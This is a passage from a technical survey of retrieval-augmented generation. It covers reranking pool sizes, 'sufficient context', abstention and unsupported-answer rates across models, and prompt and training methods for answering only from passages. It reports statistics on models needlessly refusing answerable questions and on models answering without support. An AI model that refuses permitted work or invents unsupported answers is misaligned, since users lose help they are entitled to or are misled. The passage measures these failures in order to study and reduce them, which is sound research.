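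2. Retrieve 200 candidates for each answerable question and compute recall at 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200. If it is still low at 200, work on the search or the chunks first, since no choice of *N* below that can compensate.
3. Rerank all 200 once. A pointwise reranker gives a candidate the same score whatever else is in the pool, so one can simulate a smaller pool by deleting the candidates beyond *N*. A listwise reranker needs a separate run for each *N*.
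4. For each combination of *N* and *k*, count the questions for which all the necessary passages finish in the top *k*. Repeat the count with the retriever's score mixed in.
5. Choose the smallest *N* that comes close to the best result. Compare pools question by question and compute a confidence interval. With the 300 claims that Tatar and Şener used, the uncertainty in recall@5 was up to about two points either way, so a test of that size cannot settle smaller differences.
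6. With *N* fixed, run the generator and its real context-only instruction at *k* = 1, 3, 5, 10 and 20. Record supported answers, unsupported answers and abstentions separately for questions with and without sufficient passages. This gives *s*, *m* and *g* for each *k*.
7. Decide how many needless refusals are worth accepting to avoid one unsupported answer, and choose *k* accordingly. A legal research tool and a shopping assistant may reasonably differ.
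8. Confirm the choice on the questions set aside, and repeat the procedure after replacing any model. When comparing rerankers, test each at several pool sizes. In one case that Jacob and colleagues describe, the better of two rerankers at 50 candidates was the worse one at 500.

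## Relevant passages that do not contain the answer

The third premise is that the model will indicate when the passages lack the answer. To test this, researchers must identify such passages, and they cannot do so by relevance, because near-miss passages such as the employees' leave chapter are on the right subject but do not contain the answer.

### Sufficient context

Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, illustrate the problem with a question about the "Page Not Found" error: which famous laboratory had a room 404 that held the database of error messages? A passage that explains 404 errors and lists their usual causes is very relevant but does not contain the answer, which is CERN.

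The distinction comes from Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*. They call passages sufficient if they hold everything needed for a definitive answer. Passages are insufficient if their information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory, or if the question calls for specialized knowledge that they lack. More formally, passages *C* are sufficient for a question *Q* if and only if

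there is some *A′* that is a plausible answer to *Q*, given the information in *C*.

"Plausible" means that *A′* is the right kind of answer, such as a place for a question about a birthplace, even if it is false. A passage that tells the story about CERN is therefore sufficient, although the story is a popular myth. The formal version is too loose if read literally, because "sixteen weeks" is also the right kind of answer to the contractor question. Joren and colleagues' examples show that they intend the stricter, informal version.

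Suppose the question is which country Bob lives in. "Bob lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Bob took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the passages sufficient, since no train runs from Texas to France. This judgement relies on general knowledge, which the definition allows, but the line between general and specialized knowledge is unclear. Knowing that Dublin is in Ireland surely counts as general, but a reader as strict as the one in the Paris example might object that there is also a Dublin in Ohio.

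An answer may also have to be inferred from several facts. Passages that include only the fact that Bob's mother was born in New York are insufficient to determine where Bob was born. They would be sufficient if they also included the facts that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. The model may combine facts to reach an answer as long as the passages contain all the facts it needs.

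Finally, the passages may describe two people called Bob, one from New York who plays basketball and one from California who plays volleyball. These passages are sufficient for "What sport does Bob play?" because they contain the answer for either Bob. A good response would give both sports or ask which Bob the user means. A model that answers only "basketball" has misused sufficient passages, so the fourth premise fails.

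Sufficiency also differs from entailment, an older test that starts from a known answer and checks whether the passages imply it. A running system has no known answer, but it can still check sufficiency. Passages that entail the right answer are always sufficient, while sufficient passages may entail a different one. The handbook shows how the two come apart, with passages that are all relevant to the contractor question:

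| Passages | Sufficient? | Entail "four weeks"? |
|---|---|---|
| Leave chapter for employees | No | No |
| Current appendix | Yes | Yes |
| Old appendix ("six weeks") | Yes | No |
| Both appendices, undated | No, they contradict each other | Yes, if a checker reads them one at a time |
| "Schedule C workers get four weeks" | No | No |
| The same, plus the glossary that defines Schedule C | Yes | Yes |

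The old appendix is a difficult case because it is sufficient but wrong. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tests this kind of passage by replacing the right answer with a plausible wrong one and treating abstention as the only correct response. By the definition above, the altered passage is still sufficient, so a model that repeats the wrong answer has given a supported answer. To abstain, the model would have to use its own memory, which a context-only instruction forbids.

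### What the 2024 models did

Joren and colleagues used a language model as a rater to sort many cases. They prompted it to list the smaller questions it would have to settle, including hidden assumptions and any arithmetic, answer them one by one, and then output 1 or 0. They checked its ratings against 115 deliberately difficult pairs of questions and passages, which people had labelled without using reference answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with the human labels on 93% of the pairs. An entailment model reached 83%, and a simple search for the reference answer in the passages reached 81%. With only 115 pairs, the 93% figure has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

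The rater then labelled three datasets. FreshQA pairs questions whose answers change over time with web pages that people chose as sources. The rater labelled the passages sufficient for 77% of its 452 questions. The share was only 45% for 500 questions from MuSiQue, which require several steps, even though the dataset supplies the passages and classes the questions as answerable. For HotpotQA, with five retrieved passages per question, the share was about 44%.

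The answering prompt instructed the models to use "only the provided search results" and included a warning that some might be irrelevant. It did not include the other half of a context-only instruction, which is permission to decline when the results don't contain the answer, and it required every response to end with "The answer is:".

Once models had passages, the share of questions on which they abstained fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. This drop is desirable when the passages contain the answer, and alarming only if it also occurs when they are insufficient. The 115 pairs that people labelled, 63 with sufficient passages and 52 without, show how often that happened.

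| Model | Sufficient: wrong | Sufficient: abstained | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: wrong | Insufficient: answered at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 1.6% | 9.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 4.8% | 23.1% | 15.4% | 38.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 11.1% | 9.6% | 36.5% | 46.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 4.8% | 7.7% | 19.2% | 26.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 34.6% | 44.2% |

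The last column, calculated from the abstention rates, corresponds to *g* in the earlier formula. Joren and colleagues counted only wrong answers as hallucinations. Counting correct but unsupported answers as well raises GPT-4o's hallucination rate from 15.4% to 38.5%.

Correct answers of this kind were far more common on the three large datasets. Joren and colleagues report that the leading models correctly answered 35–62% of the questions with insufficient passages. They attribute most of these answers to knowledge from training, but some remained after they removed the questions that a model could answer without any passages. Some questions had only two possible answers, so a guess was often right. In other cases the passages contained part of the answer and the model supplied the rest from training. One question was about the role that an actress from a certain film played in the series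 *Married... with Children*. The passages listed the film's actresses but not their roles in the series. Some of the remaining cases were due to rater errors.

The study's most quoted result is a rise in wrong answers from 10.2% without passages to 66.1% with insufficient ones. Rashtchian and Juan state that this result is for Gemma, the weakest model in the main comparison, so it is not typical. It also exaggerates the effect of the passages, because the 10.2% appears to cover all the questions in the dataset, while the 66.1% covers only those with insufficient passages, which are probably harder.

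Newer models have since replaced all of these. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* reports accuracy near 100% for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash on artificial two-step questions when the prompt contained the evidence. This suggests that models now make far fewer errors when the passages are sufficient to answer the question, at least for simple questions, but it doesn't show what newer models do when the evidence is missing.

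Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a newer but small model, on three-part questions for which the supplied material often covered only one or two parts. In one example, the material stated that a visa applicant must pay a health surcharge and that family members have the same healthcare entitlement as the applicant, but not what that entitlement was. A reader might easily conclude that healthcare would be free for all of them. When the prompt supplied the material without restricting the model to it, the model made unsupported claims about 71% of the missing parts. Joren and colleagues' yes-or-no label would class all such material as insufficient, although the best response answers the covered parts and abstains on the others.

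### Better search or better abstention?

A builder can use the formula from the first section, *u* = *s* · *m* + (1 − *s*) · *g*, to see the gain from improving each part. In an invented example, the passages suffice for 70% of questions, and the model gives unsupported answers to 5% of those and 50% of the rest.

| Change | Calculation | Unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.50 | 18.5% |
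| Sufficiency rises to 85% | 0.85 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.50 | 11.75% |
| Error rate on insufficient passages halves | 0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.25 | 11% |
| Error rate on sufficient passages halves | 0.70 × 0.025 + 0.30 × 0.50 | 16.75% |
| First two changes together | 0.85 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.25 | 8% |

Better search and better abstention reduce unsupported answers by nearly the same amount. If the model never refuses needlessly, better search also raises the share of supported answers from 66.5% to 80.75%, while better abstention leaves it at 66.5% and replaces unsupported answers with refusals.

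The calculation assumes that a builder can change one rate without affecting the others. But a better search may find the easy answers and miss mainly those to questions with especially convincing near-miss passages. That would raise *g*, as embedding search may have done on HaluBench.

### Selective generation and fine-tuning

The simplest use of a sufficiency rater is to abstain whenever it outputs "insufficient". Joren and colleagues rejected this because it would also block the correct answers that models give from insufficient passages. They proposed selective generation instead, which works as follows:

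1. A smaller rater, FLAMe, checks the passages in pieces of 1,600 tokens. If any piece is sufficient, the whole set counts as sufficient.
2. The generator estimates its own confidence. Gemma answered 20 times and then judged whether the answers were correct. The commercial models gave their two likeliest answers with a probability for each.
3. A logistic regression combines the two signals into an estimated probability that the answer is right: P(right) = σ(*a* + *b* · confidence + *c* · sufficiency). Here σ converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1, and the training data determine *a*, *b* and *c*.
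4. The system gives the answer if this estimate exceeds a threshold, and otherwise abstains.

A high threshold lowers coverage, the share of questions answered, and usually raises accuracy on the questions that remain. Joren and colleagues compared this method with confidence alone. At the strictest settings on HotpotQA, adding the sufficiency label raised Gemma's accuracy by more than 10 points. For Gemini, it added over 5 points when the system answered about 70% of the questions. For Gemma on MuSiQue, the regression gave the sufficiency label a weight of zero, so there was no gain.

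The method suits a system that may use the model's memory. For a context-only pipeline, the simpler rule of abstaining when the passages are insufficient is a better fit, because the correct answers the method preserves are the ones the instruction forbids. The method also checks the passages in separate pieces, so it can miss an answer that depends on both the appendix and the glossary.

Joren and colleagues also tried to train the generator to abstain. They fine-tuned two small open models on 2,000 examples, and in some runs they replaced 400 of the answers with "I don't know". The table shows the results on MuSiQue. The Llama figures appear in the first version of the paper.

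| Training | Mistral 7B: abstained | Mistral 7B: wrong | Llama 3.1 8B: abstained | Llama 3.1 8B: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8% | 59.4% | 53.6% | 26.8% |
| Reference answers only | 0% | 68.6% | 31.4% | 39.4% |
| "I don't know" in 400 random examples | 1.2% | 75.8% | 37.2% | 36.0% |
| "I don't know" in 400 examples with insufficient passages | 2.2% | 74.8% | 38.8% | 36.2% |

Both models abstained less after fine-tuning than before, even when the training data included examples of "I don't know". In slides about the work, Rashtchian, Joren and colleagues (2025) concluded that fine-tuning "does not really work".

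That conclusion seems too broad, because the set-up encouraged the models to answer. In the HotpotQA runs, more than half of the training examples had insufficient passages, and even after the replacement, about 700 of those examples still taught the model to answer. The team also selected the version of each model by its share of correct answers, which favours versions that guess. The experiment shows that adding some refusals to ordinary training data is not enough, but it leaves open whether rewarding abstention would work.

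### RINSE

A generator's confidence is a poor guide when the passages contain facts that it cannot have learned. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, tested four methods that judge sufficiency from a generated answer, using questions about invented news events. With a small generator, all four did little better than chance. They therefore built RINSE, a scorer that reads only the question and the passages, before the generator runs. It looks for three kinds of gap:

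- **Missing coverage.** The passages leave out something that the question requires. RINSE divides the question into short overlapping windows and finds the passage that best matches each one.
- **On topic, but no answer.** The passages discuss the subject without offering anything that could serve as an answer. A small question-answering model compares its best candidate answer with the option "no answer".
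- **Facts spread across passages.** No single passage is sufficient, and the set may or may not be. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters processes the question and the top five passages together. RINSE then measures how closely the model's internal state resembles the states that sufficient passages produced in training.

Its score is the sum of the three results, after putting them on a common scale:

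score = Σ (*h*_r − *c*_r − *μ*_r) / *σ*_r

Here *h*_r is the raw result of check *r*, and *c*_r is the part that the number of passages alone would predict, since larger sets tend to score higher. The mean *μ*_r and standard deviation *σ*_r come from the training data.

A scorer can often spot insufficient passages without judging sufficiency. On one dataset, counting how many of the question's words appeared in the passage separated answerable questions from unrelated ones with 99% accuracy, but this method was barely better than chance when the unanswerable questions were about the same passage. Chen and colleagues' benchmark therefore compares sufficient and insufficient versions of the same example.

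Two passages together answer the question "When was the director of the film *Parasite* born?" One identifies the director as Bong Joon-ho, and the other gives his birth year as 1969. The context becomes insufficient if the second passage is deleted or replaced with one about an award the film won, or if both passages stay but the question changes to where the director was born.

The measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the sufficient version scores higher. Ties count as half, so guessing scores 0.5. For comparison, Chen and colleagues ran Joren and colleagues' rater prompt on GPT-6 Luna, a commercial model from September 2026.

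| Dataset | How the versions differ | RINSE | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | Question changed | 0.684 | 0.799 |
| Recent Wikipedia articles | Question changed | 0.973 | 0.864 |
| NeoQA (invented news) | Passage deleted | 0.773 | 0.676 |
| HotpotQA | Passage replaced | 0.853 | 0.764 |
| MuSiQue | Passage replaced | 0.813 | 0.788 |
| IIRC | Question and passages may both differ | 0.926 | 0.813 |
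| Average | | 0.837 | 0.784 |

The best earlier method, Self-RAG, averaged 0.746. RINSE took 36.5 milliseconds for a typical question on one GPU, which is fast enough to run it on every question.

RINSE's advantage over GPT-6 Luna comes from distinguishing pairs that a yes-or-no label cannot. GPT-6 Luna output only "sufficient" or "insufficient", and it gave both versions the same label on 26–57% of pairs, depending on the dataset. Each tie earned half a point. The figures imply that GPT-6 Luna ranked the wrong version higher in at most 9% of pairs on average, compared with about 16% for RINSE, whose graded scores should rarely tie. RINSE's finer scoring helps if a system ranks sets of passages, but the comparison does not show that RINSE is better at deciding whether to answer.

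Some shortcuts also remained in the benchmark. In IIRC, the number of passages alone predicted the right version with a score of 0.891. When Chen and colleagues kept only pairs with equal numbers of passages, RINSE's score fell from 0.926 to 0.773, about the same as GPT-6 Luna's 0.774. Adding the same 20 unrelated passages to both versions also lowered RINSE's average, from 0.847 to 0.804.

RINSE did better on real search results. For 3,149 questions, only one of two retrievers, BM25 or an embedding retriever, found all the necessary passages in its top five results. RINSE scored 0.813 at identifying the complete set, compared with 0.800 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.674 for Self-RAG.

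RINSE was tested as a gate in front of 12 open models already instructed to abstain. It reduced how often they answered from insufficient passages, from an average of 63.6% to 51.1%, but also how often they answered from sufficient ones, from 86.1% to 78.3%. If passages suffice for 70% of questions, as in the invented example above, then for every 100 questions the gate would prevent about 3.75 unsupported answers and block about 5.5 answers to answerable questions. A legal research tool might accept that tradeoff, but many other services would not.

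### Searching again

When the passages are insufficient, a system can also search for the missing fact. In *S2G-RAG*, Li, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to judge whether the evidence suffices and, if not, to name what is missing. For example, if the question is which country the director of *Home Alone* was born in, a first search may reveal only that the director is Chris Columbus. The model would then output "Chris Columbus" as the target and "country of birth" as the missing attribute, and the system would add these words to its next query. The system copies useful sentences from each round into a running collection and stops after at most four rounds.

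With BM25 as the retriever and Llama 3 8B as the generator, the system gave exactly the reference answer to 43.3% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 27.5% without the judge. The judge determines when to stop and provides the next query, so this test doesn't separate the two benefits.

The judge missed sufficient evidence in 31.6% of cases, far more often than it declared evidence sufficient too early (6.4%). The 31.6% figure may be too high, because Li and colleagues counted evidence as sufficient if the search had found every document with a needed fact, even if the system had not copied the right sentence. A more serious problem for unsupported answers is that the generator still answers after the last round, even if the judge has never found the evidence sufficient. Li and colleagues did not measure how often these answers lacked support.

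Further searching cannot help if the collection lacks the answer. In *Rethinking Agentic RAG*, Zeng, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested this situation with LogicalRAG, an agent that searches for exact words and phrases joined by AND, OR and NOT. BM25 ranks only the texts that match, so a search can return nothing, whereas an embedding search always returns something.

For each of three datasets, they removed the supporting passages for 400 questions. They compared LogicalRAG with an agent that followed the same steps but used hybrid search. Both used Qwen3.5-Plus as the language model. The averages were:

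| | Hybrid search | LogicalRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 76.7% | 82.8% |
| Wrong answer | 12.8% | 8.3% |
| Correct answer despite the removal | 10.5% | 9.0% |

Wrong answers fell by about a third, which is unlikely to be due to chance with 1,200 questions. The correct answers may have come from the model's memory or from other passages that contained the fact. Depending on how many came from memory, LogicalRAG's rate of unsupported answers was between 8.3% and 17.3%, compared with 12.8% to 23.3% for hybrid search.

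Zeng and colleagues think that repeated failures of an exact search give the model a clearer sign that the evidence does not exist. They did not test this directly, for example by letting the hybrid search return nothing when its matches were weak. Exact search can also do worse on answerable questions. On collections of about 6,000 to 11,000 passages, LogicalRAG answered 78.4% correctly and the hybrid agent 80.7%. The two were level on a Wikipedia-sized collection, but with a much smaller language model LogicalRAG fell about three points behind there too, probably because the agent has to guess the words that the documents use.

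## The instruction to answer only from the passages

Most pipelines have no separate scorer to check whether the passages contain enough information to answer the question. The generator has to detect missing information itself, and the context-only instruction is its only direction to abstain when it does.

### Three demands

A complete instruction requires the generator to take its facts only from the passages, decline to answer when they don't contain enough information, and cite the passage that supports each claim.

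Meeting one demand does not guarantee the others. Given only the employees' leave chapter, a generator can take "sixteen weeks" from the text, cite the chapter accurately, and still give the manager an unsupported answer when it should have declined. Prompts also differ in which demands they include. The one Joren and colleagues used restricted models to the search results but did not permit them to decline.

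Software can check a citation fairly easily by confirming that the passage exists and contains the quoted words. Checking that the generator used only the retrieved passages is much harder, because a fact recalled from training reads the same as one taken from a passage.

### What developers recommend

A short template in Microsoft's *Safety system message templates* tells the model to take facts only from the retrieved sources and to say when they don't contain enough information. It has no instruction to cite sources.

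OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-5.4* gives a fuller version of the instruction. The model must base its claims only on the supplied context or tool output, and label any inferences. If sources conflict, it must state the conflict and attribute each side. If the context is insufficient, it must "narrow the answer or say you cannot support the claim". Separate rules require it to cite only retrieved sources and to attach each citation to a specific claim. Narrowing the answer suits questions that the passages only partly cover, like those Mohammadi tested.

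Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations* recommends restricting Claude to the supplied documents and explicitly permitting it to say "I don't know". With long documents, Claude should first copy out relevant quotations. It can also check a draft by looking for a supporting quotation for each claim and deleting claims that have none. This check would catch a remark about Irish law that appears in no passage, but it would probably miss the error in "sixteen weeks", because a quotation with that figure exists and the mistake is about whom it covers.

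The companies do not promise that these techniques always work. OpenAI calls its patterns "observed defaults, not guarantees". Microsoft warns that hostile prompts can bypass such messages and that overly strict ones make a system less useful. An earlier version of Anthropic's page said that the techniques do not eliminate hallucinations entirely. None of these guides gives a figure for how often models comply.

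Microsoft's GPT-4-era guide *Prompt engineering techniques* also argues for citations, because a model that invents a claim must then make a second error, a false citation, to support it. The argument is plausible when no passage is on the subject. But the second error is easy to make with near-miss passages, because there is always something relevant to cite.

Advice on where to put the instruction varies between models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1* recommends putting instructions both before and after a long context, which worked better in OpenAI's tests than either position alone. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* recommends stating each instruction once. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* recommends putting restrictions last, since the model may drop them if they appear too early in a complex request. Builders should therefore retest their wording whenever they change models.

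OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, which covers the company's newest models, includes no context-only wording in its prompting advice. A sample prompt for longer tasks encourages the model to make reasonable assumptions and to avoid partial answers unless it cannot proceed. In a document assistant, that prompt would work against the instruction to decline.

### How strictly to read "only"

A model cannot literally answer only from the passages, because it needs knowledge of the language to read them. The practical question is which other knowledge to allow. Suppose the prompt contains the employees' leave chapter and the appendix that gives contractors in Ireland four weeks.

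| Question | What it takes to answer | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| How much less leave does a contractor in Ireland get than an employee? | Subtraction | Twelve weeks less |
| How much leave does a contractor in Dublin get? | Knowing that Dublin is in Ireland | Four weeks |
| How much leave does a freelancer in Ireland get? | Deciding whether "contractor" includes freelancers | Contractors get four weeks; the handbook does not define freelancers |
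| Why did the company cut contractors' leave to two weeks? | Noticing a false premise | The appendix gives four weeks and mentions no cut |

Google's strictest sample prompt would block the first two answers. It forbids the model to use common sense or infer anything, and requires it to say the information is unavailable unless the text contains the exact answer. Google offers this prompt for material that contradicts what the model learned in training. In the same guide, Google warns that a broad ban such as "do not infer" can stop a model from doing basic arithmetic or combining facts from different parts of a document. It prefers telling the model to calculate and deduce from the supplied text and to use no outside information.

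OpenAI's GPT-4.1 guide has a looser alternative, which tells the model to use the documents by default but lets it add some of its own knowledge "if other basic knowledge is needed to answer, and you're confident". That permits the step from Dublin to Ireland. But it also leaves the model to decide what counts as basic, and a model can be confident about an invented answer. Allowing only specific kinds of outside knowledge, such as word meanings and geography, seems safer.

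A model may also deny a false premise without evidence when the passages neither confirm nor contradict it. If someone asks how to claim for pet insurance and the passages do not mention it, "the company offers no pet insurance" is an unsupported claim, whereas "the passages do not mention pet insurance" is accurate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* cautions that missing evidence should not automatically become a factual "no". In *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark for abstention, models denied the premise in 32.4% of responses to unanswerable questions when they had no retrieved text, and in 13.8% after a single search.

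An instruction that takes all this into account might read as follows, though this exact wording is untested:

> Take every fact from the passages. You may calculate, combine passages, and rely on the ordinary meaning of words and on basic geography. If the passages answer only part of the question, answer that part and state what is missing. If they contradict something the question assumes, point this out. Do not answer "no" just because the passages don't mention something. Cite a passage after each claim.

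### A small model that always abstained

Two studies from September 2026 reached almost opposite results on whether models obey instructions to answer only from the passages. One, *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026), tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, compressed to run on a laptop (4-bit quantization). Fasolino instructed the model to answer "based ONLY on the provided context" and otherwise to reply "Not enough information". The questions were about well-known facts, such as where the Eiffel Tower is. Each row below covers 147 runs.

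| Passages in the prompt | Correct | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Three retrieved passages | 77.6% | 12.2% |
| None, with an instruction to use its own knowledge | 83.7% | 0% |
| Three true but off-topic passages | 0% | 100% |

When given off-topic passages, the model abstained every time, even though it could answer most of the questions without any passages. Fasolino concludes that the model followed the instruction "absolutely". But the 147 runs used only 37 distinct questions, and 37 successes out of 37 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 8%. The scoring also counted a response as an abstention if it contained a phrase such as "unclear" or "not provided", even if an answer followed.

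The model's higher score without passages is consistent with the instruction working. When asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, the model answered "San Francisco 49ers" from memory but "Not enough information" when the search missed the relevant text. The second response is correct under a context-only instruction. The result does show that the instruction can prevent correct answers when the model already knows the subject. This would not happen with a private handbook, because the model has no memory of its contents.

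Fasolino then altered the retrieved passages by changing names and numbers or inserting negations, so that the Eiffel Tower might stand in Madrid.

| Passages altered | Correct answers lost | Response contained the false value | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

The second column gives the share of previously correct answers that were no longer correct. Fasolino calls this the "fooled rate", but it includes abstentions. More than half of the responses that contained a false value also did not commit to an answer. The rows cover partly different questions because the software could alter only passages with a suitable name, number or verb. Even so, the losses clearly grew with the number of altered passages.

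Few of these losses are unsupported answers as defined here. If all three passages place the tower in Madrid, the answer "Madrid" is supported but incorrect.

### Twelve models that usually answered

In the other test, Chen and colleagues, who built the RINSE scorer, told 12 open models to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. They gave each model 300 questions with sufficient passages and 300 with insufficient ones.

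The last column of the table is the rate of answering with sufficient passages minus the rate of answering with insufficient ones. A model that answered exactly when the passages were sufficient would score 100, and one that ignored the passages when deciding whether to answer would score about 0.

| Model | Answered with insufficient passages | Refused with sufficient passages | Difference in answer rates (points) |
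|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 53.7% | 29.7% | 16.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.3% | 13.3% | 22.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.3% | 16.0% | 28.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.3% | 11.3% | 27.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.7% | 27.0% | 32.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 48.7% | 11.7% | 39.6 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 99.3% | 0.3% | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 81.7% | 12.7% | 5.6 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 82.7% | 3.0% | 14.3 |
| Falcon3-7B | 68.0% | 16.3% | 15.7 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 68.0% | 7.7% | 24.3 |
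| Phi-4 | 40.0% | 18.3% | 41.7 |

Even the best of these models answered two in five of the questions it should have declined. The two kinds of error have to be read together, since Qwen3-0.6B answered fewer of the insufficient cases than Qwen3-8B only because it refused more of everything. Within the Qwen3 family, the difference in the last column mostly grows with size, which suggests larger models are better at telling the cases apart. Chen and colleagues tested nothing larger than 32 billion parameters, so we can't tell how far the improvement continues.

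### Off-topic passages and near misses

The most likely reason for the contrast is that off-topic text is much easier to recognise. Fasolino's off-topic passages had nothing to do with the question. Many of Chen and colleagues' insufficient sets were near misses, made by removing one needed passage or asking a different question about the same text. In their *Parasite* example, the replacement passage about the film's award contains a year, the kind of answer the question asks for.

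Some of Fasolino's figures fit this explanation. About 10% of responses were neither correct nor abstentions with retrieved passages, which were usually on topic, compared with no such responses with off-topic passages.

But the two studies also used different models, wordings and questions, and neither tested the same model on both off-topic and near-miss passages under the same instruction. Fasolino's model may simply tend to refuse. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a test in Japanese and English, Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer 21.3% of the questions it could have answered from the text.

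*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) suggests that models may contain usable information about whether passages are sufficient, which prompting fails to bring out. A simple classifier read the internal activations of 16 models before they generated anything. It distinguished sufficient, insufficient and contradictory passages with up to 91% accuracy, and cut false answers by up to 75% compared with the best prompt. But a classifier can also pick up on side effects of how researchers construct insufficient sets, the problem Chen and colleagues found in earlier benchmarks.

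### Newer and larger models

Newer models abstain much more often when the answer is missing, but they still don't do so reliably. The table gives some results from *DeclineCraft*. "Repeated search" means the system searches more than once before answering.

| Model | Abstained correctly, no search | One search | Repeated search | Attempted answerable questions, one search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
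| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.0% | 33.0% | 24.7% | 99.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2.0% | 60.3% | 45.0% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 43.0% | 70.3% | 52.7% | 97.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.0% | 87.7% | 84.0% | 78.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | 6.7% | 73.7% | 62.0% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.7% | 71.3% | 66.7% | 95.1% |

GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash failed to abstain correctly on nearly 30% of unanswerable questions after one search, while declining fewer than 5% of answerable ones. Both distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions far better than any of the 12 open models above, but the comparison is loose because the questions differ. *DeclineCraft* also measures retrieved and parametric knowledge together, so it is an imperfect test of a context-only instruction. Most of these models are cheaper versions, and flagship models may do better.

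One search made every model in the table decline more often than it did with no search. Repeated searching then made every model decline less often, probably because it turns up more text that looks like an answer. This is a warning for builders of agentic systems, who might expect more searching to reduce unsupported answers.

A model's settings can matter as much as the choice of model. With thinking mode on, Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted many more answerable questions, and its accuracy on them rose from 56.8% to 69.7%. But it also answered more questions it should have declined.

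In *LIT-RAGBench*, Claude Sonnet 4 needlessly declined an average of 25.9% of answerable questions, the highest rate of any model tested. The rate was 14.8% in Japanese and 37.0% in English, so the language of the documents can affect how often a model declines. Claude Sonnet 4 also detected every contradiction between sources and abstained, while many other models relied on one source and missed the conflict.

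*MuninAI* (2026), which describes a research assistant that small groups can host themselves, reports a similar shift towards caution. When the prompt included five retrieved abstracts, the abstention rate of Qwen3.6 rose from 22.6% to 74.9%, and that of Qwen3.8 from 4.0% to 49.8%. Both scored worse overall than with no retrieved text, because they stopped answering from memory when the search missed the relevant document. *MuninAI* treats this as a defect, but it is mostly the desired behaviour for a context-only pipeline. It also shows that newer models do not always answer when given near-miss passages. A third model, gpt-oss-20b, ended its turn without a final answer on 162 of 199 questions, which a careless evaluation might count as abstention.

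Rewording the instruction has limits too. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* compared five abstention policies on three small models. The models abstained reliably when the evidence was missing, but when an edited passage supported a wrong answer, and so counted as sufficient, they answered 41.6% of the questions despite an explicit instruction to abstain. Adding a check for conflict cut that rate to 13.3% but also discarded many correct answers.

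### Training a model to decline

Developers can also train the generator to abstain, and Chen and colleagues describe several ways. Supervised fine-tuning uses examples of refusals. Preference training, as in Trust-Align, raises the probability of the better of two responses. Reinforcement learning, as in TruthRL and GRACE, assigns different rewards to correct answers, hallucinations and abstentions.

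A simple version of such a reward is +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −*L* for a wrong answer. As with the benchmark scoring discussed earlier, answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the model's probability of being right exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). The rewards in RRPO and BAR-RAG set no such threshold.

Chen and colleagues object that *p* depends on what the model remembers as well as on the passages. Suppose a training question asks for the capital of Australia and the passages discuss only Sydney. A model that answers "Canberra" from memory gets the full reward, even though a context-only instruction would require it to decline. Over many such questions, the model learns the limits of its own knowledge. These match the limits of the passages only if the model already knows what the passages contain, and retrieval is of little use in that case.

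The objection is convincing for rewards based on correctness alone. It is weaker if the reward also depends on the passages, for example by giving credit for "Canberra" only when a passage supports it. *GRACE* (2026) aims to improve accuracy, grounding and abstention together, and notes that existing methods often treat them as separate goals. Chen and colleagues did not test Trust-Align, TruthRL or GRACE, so their objection remains an argument about what the training rewards. As a remedy, they suggest letting a sufficiency scorer supply part of the reward. Training on invented facts would also help, because the model could not earn any reward by answering from memory.

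Developers also have to repeat this training for each new version of a model, and later training for other purposes can erode its effects. Customers who use a commercial model through an API can often supply training examples but cannot change the training objective.

### Weighing refusals against unsupported answers

A stricter prompt or a more cautious model usually reduces unsupported answers at the price of more over-refusal. How good that trade is depends on the search. Let *s* again be the share of questions with sufficient passages. If the cautious option lowers the rate of answering without sufficient passages by Δ*g* and raises the rate of needless refusals by Δ*r*, then

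needless refusals per unsupported answer avoided = *s* · Δ*r* / [(1 − *s*) · Δ*g*]

For example, Qwen3-14B was more cautious than the larger Qwen3-32B. Its answer rate was 8 points lower on the insufficient cases, and its refusal rate was 15.3 points higher on the sufficient ones.

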